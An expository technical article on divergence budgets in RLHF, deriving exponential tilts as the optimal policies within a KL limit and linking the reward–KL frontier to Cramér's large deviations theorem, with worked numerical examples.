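# Large deviations theory and the trade-off between divergence budget and proxy gain

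## What is a divergence budget, and what is it spent on?

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further so that its answers suit the people who use it. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to raise the reward model's score. That score is an imperfect measure of what people want, so too much training on it can produce bad answers that score well. To prevent this, developers limit how far the model may move from where it started. A divergence budget is a numerical limit of this kind. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a budget fixed in advance as the consensus recipe against this failure.

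Each divergence budget sets an upper limit on the average score of any model within it. The mathematics of this limit comes from large deviations theory, the branch of probability theory that studies how fast the chance of an unusual average shrinks as the sample grows. Knowing the limit helps in judging a training method, because it shows how much higher the average score could have been within the same budget.

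### The reference policy and the two rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, it is the probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before optimisation. It is usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it can also be an earlier checkpoint of the same training run.

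The proxy reward, r, is the score that training raises, typically the reward model's output for a prompt and a response. The true reward is the quantity people care about. Nobody can observe it directly, and human judgments are expensive, so experiments often use a larger "gold" reward model to stand in for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold model of 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses. They then trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, so they could track both the proxy and gold rewards.

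### KL divergence on three responses

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response y, take the density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), which is the factor by which the response has become more likely. Take its logarithm, and average over the responses that the new policy π produces:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose a model can answer a prompt in only three ways, A, B and C, and training shifts their probabilities as follows.

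| Response | Proxy reward | π_ref | π | Density ratio | Log of ratio | π × log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.173 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.17 | 0.154 | 0.054 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.693 | 0.277 |

The last column adds up to 0.158 nats, and expected proxy reward rises from 0.70 to 1.15. A single log-ratio can be negative, as it is for A, but the total cannot be negative, and it is zero only when every response has the same probability under both policies.

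The scale is logarithmic, so a small number of nats can correspond to a large change. At 10 nats, a policy's responses are typically about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as they were under the reference policy.

KL divergence also depends on the order of the two policies. A policy π that always answers C has KL(π‖π_ref) = log 5, or 1.61 nats, but KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite because π gives no probability to A and B. Budgets use the first direction, in which dropping familiar responses adds fairly little divergence, while producing responses that the reference policy almost never gave adds a lot.

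### Two forms of the problem

The budget can enter the training problem as a hard constraint:

maximise E_π[r] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K

Here E_π[r] is the expected proxy reward under the new policy and K is the budget. It can also enter as a penalty:

maximise E_π[r] − (1/β) · KL(π‖π_ref)

The coefficient 1/β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence. (Many papers write β for the coefficient itself, so their β is the inverse of this one.) When the coefficient is 1, the policy in the table gains 0.45 reward over the reference policy and loses 0.158 to the penalty, for a net gain of 0.29. Always answering C gains 1.30 and loses 1.61, which is worse than leaving the model alone. When the coefficient is 0.1, always answering C is the better of the two, with a net gain of 1.14 compared with 0.43 for the policy in the table. Both forms of the problem have the same family of best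 policies, the exponential tilts, which reweight the reference distribution by exp(βr).

A developer who sets the penalty coefficient does not know in advance how many nats the model will diverge. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that runs with the same coefficient and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. They therefore used a controller that, in effect, solves the constrained problem by adjusting the coefficient in the penalised one. It raised the coefficient when the measured KL was above a target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2% per step. The targets were 6 nats when they trained a model to write descriptively and 10 nats when they trained it to write cheerfully.

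### Best-of-n and KL-penalised RL

Most of the literature on this trade-off studies two procedures. The first, best-of-n, draws n responses from the reference policy, scores each with the proxy reward, and returns the highest scorer. The returned responses follow a new distribution, even though the model's weights haven't changed. With n = 2 in the example above, A is returned only if both draws are A, which has probability 0.25, while C is returned if either draw is C, which has probability 0.36. Raising n shifts the distribution further towards high scorers, but requires generating n responses for every one returned.

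KL-penalised RL changes the weights. The current policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm subtracts the penalty. It then adjusts the weights to make answers with a high net score more likely, and repeats the cycle with the updated policy. For years the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits the size of each update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which gives the reward once, at the end of the response, but applies the penalty to every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it. Some newer algorithms put the penalty in the loss function instead of the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the common ways of doing this produce biased gradients, so training no longer optimises the penalised objective as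 written.

### Why training stays near the reference policy

One reason for the penalty is that the reward model's scores are reliable only for responses like those it was trained on, which came largely from the reference policy or models close to it. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave the same reason in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and added that the penalty preserves variety by discouraging the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

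The other main reason is that the reference policy can already do many things the reward does not measure. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues had labellers judge only how cheerful or descriptive a passage was, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) states the general assumption that a small divergence implies the reference model's capabilities largely survive.

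Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned models on new tasks and then tested them on unrelated older benchmarks. KL from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting better than any other quantity they tried. A quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and in some cases a larger KL did not come with more forgetting. Both papers used KL(π_ref‖π), the reverse of the direction that budgets limit, so they support the assumption that KL tracks lost abilities only indirectly.

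Some projects train without the penalty. When a program checks a model's answers to mathematics problems, the reward no longer depends on a reward model fitted to the reference policy's outputs, so the first reason for the penalty is much weaker. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large reasoning projects from 2025 that trained successfully without an explicit KL term. Its more basic objection is that a budget limits the damage a faulty proxy can do without correcting the proxy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) favours keeping the penalty for models that have already been through supervised fine-tuning, because its experiments showed benefits for stability and variety. As training went on, however, the KL term came to dominate the loss, so the developers periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent snapshot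 of the trained one. After each reset, the KL count restarts at zero and no longer measures the distance from the original model.

### Proxy gain, the frontier and gain per nat

The proxy gain of a policy is its expected proxy reward minus that of the reference policy. The frontier, G(K), is the largest proxy gain any policy can have within K nats of the reference policy. In the three-response example, G(0.158) is at least 0.45, since the policy in the table achieves that much. G stays at 1.30 from 1.61 nats onwards, because always answering C gives the highest possible proxy reward.

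Gain per nat can mean either the average or the marginal gain. The average is G(K)/K, the total gain divided by the whole budget. The marginal gain is the slope of G at K, the rate of gain from a small increase in the budget, and is the relevant figure for deciding whether to raise the limit. The two can differ greatly. In the example, the first 0.158 nats add 0.45 of reward, or about 2.8 per nat, while the remaining 1.45 nats needed to reach always answering C add another 0.85, or less than 0.6 per nat.

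A policy can also diverge from the reference policy without gaining any reward. If A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the expected reward is 0.70, the same as under the reference policy, but the divergence is 0.12 nats. Gao and colleagues observe that in real training, some changes to a policy increase the KL without moving either the proxy or the gold score, while small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL. They therefore advise against using KL to compare how hard two different methods have optimised. KL is still suitable for comparing a policy with the frontier, because that comparison is meant to show wasted divergence.

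### Tokens, responses and prompts

A language model writes one token at a time, and the KL of a whole response breaks up accordingly. At each position the two models have two distributions over the next token, with a KL between them. The KL of the whole response is the sum of these per-token terms, averaged over the texts that the new policy writes:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ Σ_t KL(π(·|y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|y_<t)) ]

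where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t, and every distribution also depends on the prompt. A figure in nats therefore means little without a response length. The passages in the style experiments by Ziegler and colleagues ran to 24 tokens, so 10 nats came to about 0.4 nats per token. Spread over a response of 1,000 tokens, the same budget would leave 0.01 per token. At the other extreme, Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy at a KL of 250 on summaries of under 48 tokens, which is more than 5 nats per token.

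Nobody can compute the whole-response figure exactly, because the sum runs over every possible text. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain that the usual method is to sample responses from the new policy and average their log-ratios. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can even be negative. In the example, a single draw of A would give −0.69. Their own estimator computes the KL over the full vocabulary at each position of the sampled text, instead of using only the sampled token. Its variance is never larger than that of the usual method.

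Reported figures are usually also averaged over prompts, and the budget may be too. Aouad and colleagues constrain the average, so a policy can diverge by 20 nats on one prompt and 0 on the next and still average 10. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) applies the limit to each prompt separately. For the same budget, constraining the average allows at least as much proxy reward, because the policy can diverge more on the prompts where doing so raises the reward most. However, the average doesn't show how far the policy has moved on any particular prompt.

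### The first plots of reward against KL

The KL penalty is older than RLHF for large language models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) traces it to Jaques and colleagues, who used it to fine-tune smaller sequence models and called the method "conservative fine-tuning" in 2017 and "KL-control" in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to a pretrained model of the GPT-2 family and plotted reward against KL, a kind of plot that became standard in later papers.

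Their plot already included an estimate of the highest reward attainable at each KL. To compute it, they used a sentiment classifier as a fully known reward, sampled many continuations from the reference model, and reweighted them by exponentiated reward. After 2 million training episodes, their policies fell well short of the estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap. They had to leave the estimate out at larger divergences because the reweighting would have needed too many samples.

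Stiennon and colleagues plotted human preference instead of proxy reward on the vertical axis, and their curve rose and then fell, an early observation of overoptimization. Two years later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL during training. Its explanation was that for small changes in a policy, reward changes in proportion to the size of the change and KL in proportion to its square. One of the paper's "bolder guesses" was that this relationship might be an upper bound on the reward that RL can reach at a given KL.

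## Which policy earns the most proxy reward within a fixed KL budget?

The best policy within a KL budget is an exponential tilt of the reference policy. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z(β)

Z(β) is the average of exp(βr) under the reference policy, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Its logarithm, Λ(β), is the cumulant generating function of the reward. When the tilt strength β is 0, the tilted policy equals the reference policy. As β grows, probability moves onto the responses with the highest reward.

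In the three-response example, A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the tilt multiplies their probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives weights of 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.79, gives the new policy. The table shows the result for β = 1 and β = 2.

| | Reference policy | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.037 |
| Probability of B | 0.300 | 0.292 | 0.163 |
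| Probability of C | 0.200 | 0.529 | 0.801 |
| Expected proxy reward | 0.700 | 1.350 | 1.764 |
| Proxy gain | 0 | 0.650 | 1.064 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.323 | 0.915 |
| Λ(β) | 0 | 1.027 | 2.613 |

The density ratio of a tilt depends only on the reward, so responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, and the tilt uses no divergence on changes that don't affect reward. It also never produces a response that the reference policy could not. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, shows that if rewards lie between −B and B, the tilt changes any response's probability by at most a factor of exp(2βB) in either direction.

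### The identity behind the result

One identity proves that the tilt is optimal. For any policy π, and any positive β for which Λ(β) is finite:

E_π[r] − KL(π‖π_ref)/β = Λ(β)/β − KL(π‖π_β)/β

The left side is the penalised objective. To derive the right side, start from the definition of the tilt and take logarithms:

log[π_β(y)/π_ref(y)] = βr(y) − Λ(β)

For the tilt, then, a response's log-ratio is a straight-line function of its reward. Now take any other policy π. Its log-ratio to the reference policy is its log-ratio to the tilt plus the tilt's log-ratio to the reference policy. Averaging over the responses that π produces gives

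KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π‖π_β) + βE_π[r] − Λ(β)

Dividing by β and rearranging yields the identity.

On the right side, only the term −KL(π‖π_β)/β depends on π. It is zero for the tilt and negative for every other policy, so the tilt is the unique maximiser of the penalised objective. The maximum value is Λ(β)/β, and any other policy falls short of it by KL(π‖π_β)/β.

In the example, with β = 1, the best possible value is 1.027. The policy from the earlier table, with probabilities 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, scores 0.992, and the shortfall of 0.035 is its KL divergence from the tilt. Always answering C scores 0.391. The shortfall of 0.637 is again the KL divergence from the tilt, which equals log(1/0.529) because the tilt answers C 52.9% of the time.

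*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof for a finite set of outputs, which covers any language model with a limit on response length. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) proves the same result for general distributions, including continuous ones, provided the average of exp(βr) is finite.

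### From a penalty to a fixed budget

Solving the identity for expected reward gives

E_π[r] = [KL(π‖π_ref) + Λ(β) − KL(π‖π_β)] / β

A policy within the budget has KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K, so its expected reward is at most (K + Λ(β))/β for every β. If the tilt with strength β has a KL divergence of exactly K nats from π_ref, it reaches this bound. Every other policy within the budget falls below the bound because its divergence from the tilt is positive. The tilt that uses the whole budget is therefore the unique optimum.

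With a budget of 0.323 nats in the example, setting β = 2 in the formula gives a valid but loose ceiling of 1.468. Setting β = 1 gives 1.350, the reward the tilt attains. *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* (Csiszár and Breuer, 2015) shows that the lowest ceiling over all values of β always equals the supremum of expected reward within the budget, even when no policy attains it.

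To find the right β, one needs the tilt's expected reward and its KL as functions of β. Both come from Λ. The expected reward is the derivative Λ′(β), and the divergence is βΛ′(β) − Λ(β), an expression that large deviations theory knows as a rate function. The equation to solve is therefore

βΛ′(β) − Λ(β) = K

The left side starts at zero and rises at a rate of β times the variance of the reward under the tilt. Unless every response has the same reward, that rate is positive, so each attainable K corresponds to exactly one β, which a simple numerical search can find. In the example, a budget of 0.5 nats requires β = 1.29 and gives a proxy gain of 0.81.

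The constrained and penalised problems have the same family of solutions. Each penalty coefficient 1/β selects one tilt of the reference policy, and that tilt is also the best policy for a budget equal to its KL divergence from the reference. A small increase dβ adds variance × dβ to the expected proxy reward and β × variance × dβ to the divergence, where the variance is that of the proxy reward under the tilted policy. The coefficient 1/β is therefore also the rate at which the best achievable expected reward rises per nat of extra budget.

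*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) reaches the same solution through convexity. Expected reward is linear in the policy, so an equal mixture of two policies earns the average of their rewards. KL is strictly convex, so if the two policies differ, the mixture's divergence is less than the average of theirs. Two different policies therefore cannot tie for the best reward within a budget, because their mixture would earn the same reward with some budget left over, which could be used to earn more. Convexity also rules out local optima that are not global, at least for a training method that can choose any distribution over responses. This may not hold when training adjusts a neural network's weights, because reward need not be linear, nor KL convex, in the weights.

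The same problem arose earlier in finance. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, asked how low a portfolio's expected payoff could fall if the true distribution of market conditions lay within k nats of the estimated one. This reverses the sign of the reward, so the solution is the estimated distribution tilted towards bad outcomes. They note that actuaries call such distributions Esscher transforms, and that in statistical mechanics they correspond to the canonical distribution, with the tilt strength as an inverse temperature. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) treats the problem as one of a family in which a decision-maker guards against every distribution within some distance of a best guess. The tilted distribution is a danger in those problems but the target in alignment training, where it may also be dangerous if the proxy reward is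 faulty.

### What the tilt asks of each token

The tilt reweights whole responses, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Its next-token probabilities under the tilt are

π_β(y_t | y_<t) = π_ref(y_t | y_<t) · W(y_≤t) / W(y_<t)

where W of a partial response is the average of exp(βr) over the ways the reference policy might complete it. A token becomes more likely if it improves the prospects of a high-reward ending, even if nothing in the token itself earns reward.

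*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) works this out for a simplified model in which each token depends only on the one before it and the reward is a sum over neighbouring pairs of tokens. In this model, W comes from multiplying by a matrix once for each token left to write. The matrix's entries are the transition probabilities times exp(βr). The optimal policy therefore changes with position, even though the reference policy uses the same transition probabilities throughout.

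A real language model has no such shortcut, so computing W would require a sum over every possible continuation. Moitra and colleagues cite an earlier result in which they proved a similar difficulty for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise in stages. For certain simple quadratic rewards, even approximate sampling from the tilt is intractable unless NP-hard problems have efficient randomised algorithms. The frontier G(K) is therefore an upper limit for any distribution, but a training run may be unable to reach it with a reasonable amount of compute.

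### Budgets that no tilt can match

As β grows without limit, the tilt approaches the reference policy restricted to the highest-reward responses. If those responses have total reference probability p, the divergence of this limiting policy is log(1/p). Breuer and Csiszár show that a larger budget cannot increase the expected reward further, since every response already has the maximum reward. In the example, C has probability 0.2, so G stays flat beyond 1.61 nats. Similarly, if a correct answer to a mathematics problem has reward 1 and any other answer has reward 0, a policy needs 1.61 nats to always solve a problem that the reference policy solves 20% of the time, and 6.9 nats if the reference policy solves it once in a thousand attempts.

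With a learned reward model, the limit is usually high because scores rarely tie, so the best response may be a single text. If that text has 200 tokens and the reference policy gives each of them a probability of one half, increasing the budget beyond about 139 nats earns no more proxy reward.

Above the limit, there may be more than one optimal policy. When several responses share the top reward, the spare budget allows probability to shift among them without changing the expected reward.

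Other exceptions arise when rewards have no upper bound. If Λ(β) is infinite for every positive β, any positive budget allows unlimited expected reward, which is the problem of heavy tails. In an intermediate case, Λ(β) is finite up to some β_max and infinite beyond it. If the tilt at β_max has finite expected reward, its KL divergence is also finite. Breuer and Csiszár show that for any budget larger than this divergence, expected reward has a least upper bound that no policy attains.

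Suppose rewards under the reference policy are positive numbers with a density proportional to exp(−r)/(1 + r)³. Their mean is 0.35. Tilting works up to β = 1, where the exponential factor cancels and leaves a density proportional to 1/(1 + r)³. This tilted distribution has a mean of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.48 nats from the reference. With a larger budget, a policy can keep this distribution almost unchanged and move a tiny amount of probability to extremely high rewards. As that amount shrinks and those rewards grow, the policy's gain approaches but never reaches one extra unit of reward per extra nat.

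A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so if every reward is finite, Λ(β) is finite at every β and a best policy always exists. The intermediate case still matters for theory because calculations often replace the actual rewards with a smooth distribution that has an unbounded tail.

### Dividing a budget among prompts

So far the budget has applied to a single prompt. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) instead limits the average KL over a distribution of prompts to K. The optimal policy is a tilt on every prompt with the same β, chosen so that the average KL equals K.

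The identity holds for each prompt separately, with a different Λ for each. If we use the same β for every prompt and average the identities, every term becomes an average over prompts, and the argument for a fixed budget applies as before. The prompts must share β because an extra nat of divergence adds reward at a rate of 1/β. If two prompts had different values of β, shifting some divergence to the one with the smaller β would raise the average reward without changing the average divergence.

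When all prompts share one β and the tilt is small, prompts whose responses differ more in reward use more of the KL budget. The KL on a prompt is then roughly β²V/2 and the proxy gain roughly βV, where V is the variance of the prompt's reward under the reference policy.

Suppose two prompts are equally common. The first is the three-response example, with a reward variance of 0.61. The second has the same reference probabilities but rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, so its variance is a quarter as large. With β = 1, the policy diverges by 0.323 nats on the first prompt and 0.084 on the second, for gains of 0.650 and 0.164. The average divergence is 0.203 nats and the average gain is 0.407. Limiting each prompt separately to 0.203 nats would yield gains of 0.515 and 0.258, or 0.387 on average. Letting divergence vary between prompts therefore increases the proxy gain by about 5% in this example.

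*R²Orch* (2026), a paper on training a model to coordinate AI agents, derives the equal tilt in the small-budget approximation and applies it to reward normalization. Some RL implementations divide each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation on that prompt, which makes the effective tilt stronger on prompts whose rewards vary little and so departs from the optimal allocation. Dividing by a single number for the whole batch preserves the optimal allocation.

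When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the reference policy's success rate. A small budget therefore goes mostly to problems that the model solves about half the time. With β = 1, a problem with a 50% success rate receives 0.11 nats and one with a 1% success rate receives 0.01. For a strong tilt, however, the variance under the reference policy no longer predicts how the budget is divided. With β = 5, the easier problem receives 0.65 nats, close to its maximum of log 2, while the harder one receives 2.09. At this tilt, the policy solves the easier problem nearly every time, so its reward hardly varies, whereas it solves the harder one about 60% of the time.

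The optimal allocation of the KL budget across prompts depends on the spread of the proxy's scores, whatever causes that spread. If a reward model gives erratic scores on some kind of prompt, the optimal policy diverges more on those prompts, just as it would if the responses really differed in quality.

### Near-optimal policies lie near the tilt

The identity also limits how different a nearly optimal policy can be. Let π_β be the tilt that spends the whole budget K. Suppose another policy π stays within the budget and has an expected proxy reward within ε of the tilt's. Yang and colleagues prove that

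KL(π‖π_β) ≤ βε

Applying the identity to both policies and subtracting shows that the divergence of π from the tilt equals β times its reward shortfall, minus any unused budget. The shortfall is at most ε and the unused budget cannot be negative, so the bound of βε follows. A policy that uses the whole budget and falls short of the best reward by ε has a divergence of exactly βε nats from the tilt.

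The policy with probabilities 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 is such a case. Its KL is 0.158 nats and its expected reward is 1.150. The tilt with the same KL has β = 0.687, probabilities of 0.265, 0.316 and 0.419, and an expected reward of 1.154. The shortfall is just under 0.004, so the policy is 0.0026 nats from the tilt. By Pinsker's inequality, which uses KL to bound differences in probability, the policy and the tilt differ by at most √(0.0026/2), or 3.6 percentage points, in the probability they give any set of responses. The largest actual difference is 3.4 points, for response B.

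Csiszár and Breuer had earlier proved a more general version, which also covers policies that exceed the budget. If a policy exceeds the budget by γ nats, its distance from the tilt is at most γ + βε. This is useful because measured KL is noisy, so a run that appears to be within its budget may be slightly over it.

A method that earns nearly the maximum proxy reward for its KL must therefore produce nearly the same typical responses as the tilt, whether it changes the model's weights, filters samples or alters how the model picks tokens. If the tilt favours responses that exploit flaws in the reward model, the method will too. A method that avoids those responses earns less proxy reward at the same KL, so it looks less efficient on a reward–KL plot.

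How much this constrains a method depends on β. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, β is 20, and a policy that uses its whole budget but misses the best reward by 0.1 is 2 nats from the tilt. At that distance the two can behave quite differently, even if a shortfall of 0.1 is hardly visible on a plot. The lemma is most informative when the budget is small, or when the shortfall is tiny compared with the penalty coefficient. It gives no bound once the budget reaches log(1/p), because no finite β corresponds to that budget. In the example, the optimum at that point is to answer C every time. A policy that answers A once in a million attempts earns almost the same reward but is infinitely far from that optimum in KL.

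A policy with a small divergence from the tilt can also produce rare outputs at a very different rate. Suppose the tilt produces some harmful response once in a billion attempts and another policy produces it once in ten thousand. The rates differ by a factor of 100,000, but this adds only about 0.001 nats to the divergence between the policies. Two policies can therefore both be almost on the frontier, with nearly identical typical behaviour, and still differ greatly in how often they produce the responses that matter most for safety.

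## What does large deviations theory say about this limit?

The divergence of a tilt, βΛ′(β) − Λ(β), also describes how quickly unusually high averages become rare. Suppose someone draws m independent responses from the reference policy and averages their rewards. When m is large, the average is almost always close to the expected reward. The probability that it reaches some higher value a shrinks exponentially as m grows, at a rate equal to the smallest KL divergence that can raise the expected reward to a. Knowing this rate for each a therefore determines the frontier.

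### The probability of an unusual average

The chance of an average above a tends to zero for any a above the mean, by the law of large numbers. Ordinary deviations, which shrink in proportion to 1/√m, roughly follow a bell curve, by the central limit theorem. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains that neither theorem gives the speed at which the probability of a fixed deviation falls. The bell curve can be badly wrong that far from the mean. For 100 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, it gives a probability of about 8 in 10²⁴, but the true figure is about 8 in 10³¹.

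Insurers care about such errors, because their total payout is a sum of many claims and an unusually large total could ruin them. Cramér (1938), in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, solved the problem with this background in mind. In modern form, Cramér's theorem states that for a above the mean

P(average of m rewards ≥ a) ≈ exp(−m · I(a)), where I(a) = sup over β of [βa − Λ(β)]

The function I is the rate function, and "sup" means the least upper bound, which is usually a maximum. The sign ≈ applies only to the exponent, meaning that −(1/m) · log P tends to I(a) as m grows. The draws must be independent and come from the same distribution. If Λ(β) is infinite for every positive β, then I(a) is zero for every a above the mean, and the probability falls more slowly than any exponential as m grows.

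The derivative of βa − Λ(β) is zero at the maximum, so Λ′(β) = a. The β that solves this equation is the strength of the tilt whose expected reward is a.

For a fair coin, let heads have reward 1 and tails 0. Then Λ(β) = log[(1 + exp β)/2], and the tilt is a coin that lands heads with probability exp β/(1 + exp β). To raise this probability to 0.7, β must be log(7/3), or 0.847. The rate is

I(0.7) = 0.7 · log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.5) = 0.0823 nats per toss

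For 70 or more heads in 100 tosses, the theorem's estimate is exp(−8.23), or about 2.7 in 10,000.

### Why the probability falls at this rate

One half of the proof shows that the probability is at most exp(−m · I(a)), and the other half shows that it is not much smaller than that.

For the upper bound, choose any β ≥ 0. Whenever the average reaches a, the quantity exp(β × total reward) is at least exp(βma). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Since the draws are independent, the mean of exp(β × total reward) is exp(mΛ(β)), so

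P(average ≥ a) ≤ exp(−m[βa − Λ(β)])

This holds for every β ≥ 0 and every m, including m = 1. For 70 heads in 100 tosses, β = 0.2 gives a bound of about 3 in 100, and β = 2 gives a useless bound above 1. The best choice, β = 0.847, gives 2.7 in 10,000.

The lower bound uses a change of measure, which computes an event's probability under one distribution using another that makes the event common. Here the other distribution is the tilt with mean a. A sequence of m draws with average exactly a is exp(−m · I(a)) times as likely under the reference policy as under the tilt. If the average is a + ε, the factor falls to exp(−m[I(a) + βε]). For large m, the tilt puts nearly half its probability on averages between a and a + ε, so the reference policy must give those averages a probability of at least about half of exp(−m[I(a) + βε]). After taking logarithms and dividing by m, the half makes no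 difference in the limit, and ε can be arbitrarily small.

### The rate function is the least KL divergence

The same function I gives the lowest divergence at which a policy can reach a given expected reward. By the identity from the previous section, a policy's divergence from the reference policy is βE_π[r] − Λ(β) plus its divergence from the tilt, which is never negative. If the policy's expected reward is at least a, its divergence from the reference policy is therefore at least βa − Λ(β), for every β ≥ 0. The highest of these lower bounds is I(a), and the tilt with mean a attains it. For a at or above the reference policy's expected reward,

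I(a) = the smallest KL(π‖π_ref) among policies with E_π[r] ≥ a

The frontier asks the question in reverse, fixing the divergence and looking for the highest expected reward:

G(K) = (the largest a with I(a) ≤ K) − E_ref[r]

The frontier G is the inverse of the rate function I, shifted down by the starting reward. In the three-response example, the tilt with β = 1 has an expected reward of 1.350 and a divergence of 0.323 nats, so I(1.350) = 0.323 and G(0.323) = 0.650. If the reference policy answers the prompt 100 times, the estimated chance that its average reward reaches 1.350 is exp(−32.3), or about 1 in 10¹⁴.

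Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, proves that the rate function and the least KL still agree when no tilt has mean a, though in that case policies may be able to approach the least KL but not reach it. In the earlier example where no tilt has a mean above 1, I(a) is the straight line a − 0.52 for a > 1.

If the highest possible reward has probability p under the reference distribution, the rate at that reward is log(1/p). This is also the divergence budget at which the frontier becomes flat. The same rate follows from averages of independent draws. The average of m draws equals the maximum only if every draw attains it, which has probability pᵐ, so the probability decays exponentially in m at rate log(1/p).

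Yu also gives a proof of Cramér's theorem that shows more directly why KL appears. Restricting the reference distribution to an event of probability P makes every outcome in the event 1/P times as likely, so the restricted distribution has a divergence of exactly log(1/P) from the reference. If the event is that m draws have an average reward of at least a, then each draw has an expected reward of at least a given the event, so its distribution is at least I(a) nats from the reference. Because the reference draws are independent, the divergence of the whole sequence is at least the sum of the divergences of the single draws, so log(1/P) is at least m · I(a).

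The other direction starts with any policy whose expected reward is slightly above a. A long sequence of its draws almost always has an average above a, so restricting the distribution of sequences to those with such an average changes its divergence very little. Any distribution confined to the event has a divergence of at least log(1/P), so log(1/P) is at most slightly more than m times the policy's KL. Choosing a policy with nearly the least KL completes the proof.

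*Large deviations* (Varadhan, 2008) describes the general principle as an "entropy cost". One estimates a rare event's probability by replacing the original distribution with one under which the event is typical, then computing the KL divergence between them. Each such replacement gives a lower bound on the probability, and the one with the smallest KL divergence gives the true rate. A developer with a divergence budget solves the same minimisation, but uses the new distribution as a policy rather than as a tool in a proof.

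### What the estimate leaves out

Cramér's theorem gives the correct exponent but omits factors that change more slowly than an exponential. The table compares its estimates with exact probabilities for 100 tosses of a fair coin.

| Share of heads at least | Rate (nats per toss) | Estimate | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0201 | 0.13 | 0.028 |
| 70% | 0.0823 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
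| 80% | 0.1927 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 90% | 0.3681 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 100% | 0.6931 | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ |

At 70%, the estimate is almost seven times too high. The change of measure explains this factor. A coin with a 70% chance of heads gives 70 or more heads in about 55% of batches of 100 tosses. A sequence with exactly 70 heads is exp(−8.23) times as likely under the fair coin as under this one, and each extra head multiplies this ratio by 3/7. Sequences with many extra heads therefore contribute little. Weighting by the factors of 3/7 reduces the 55% to 14.7%, and multiplying by exp(−8.23), about 2.7 in 10,000, gives the exact probability of 3.9 in 100,000.

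For rewards that vary continuously, the missing factor is approximately 1/(βs√(2πm)), where s is the standard deviation of the reward under the tilt. Cramér's original theorem contained the 1/√m, but its conditions excluded coin tosses, whose totals are whole numbers. Yu restates a later result that covers coin tosses and multiplies the factor by β/(1 − exp(−β)), which is 1.48 here. The corrected estimate is 4.1 in 100,000, within 4% of the exact value.

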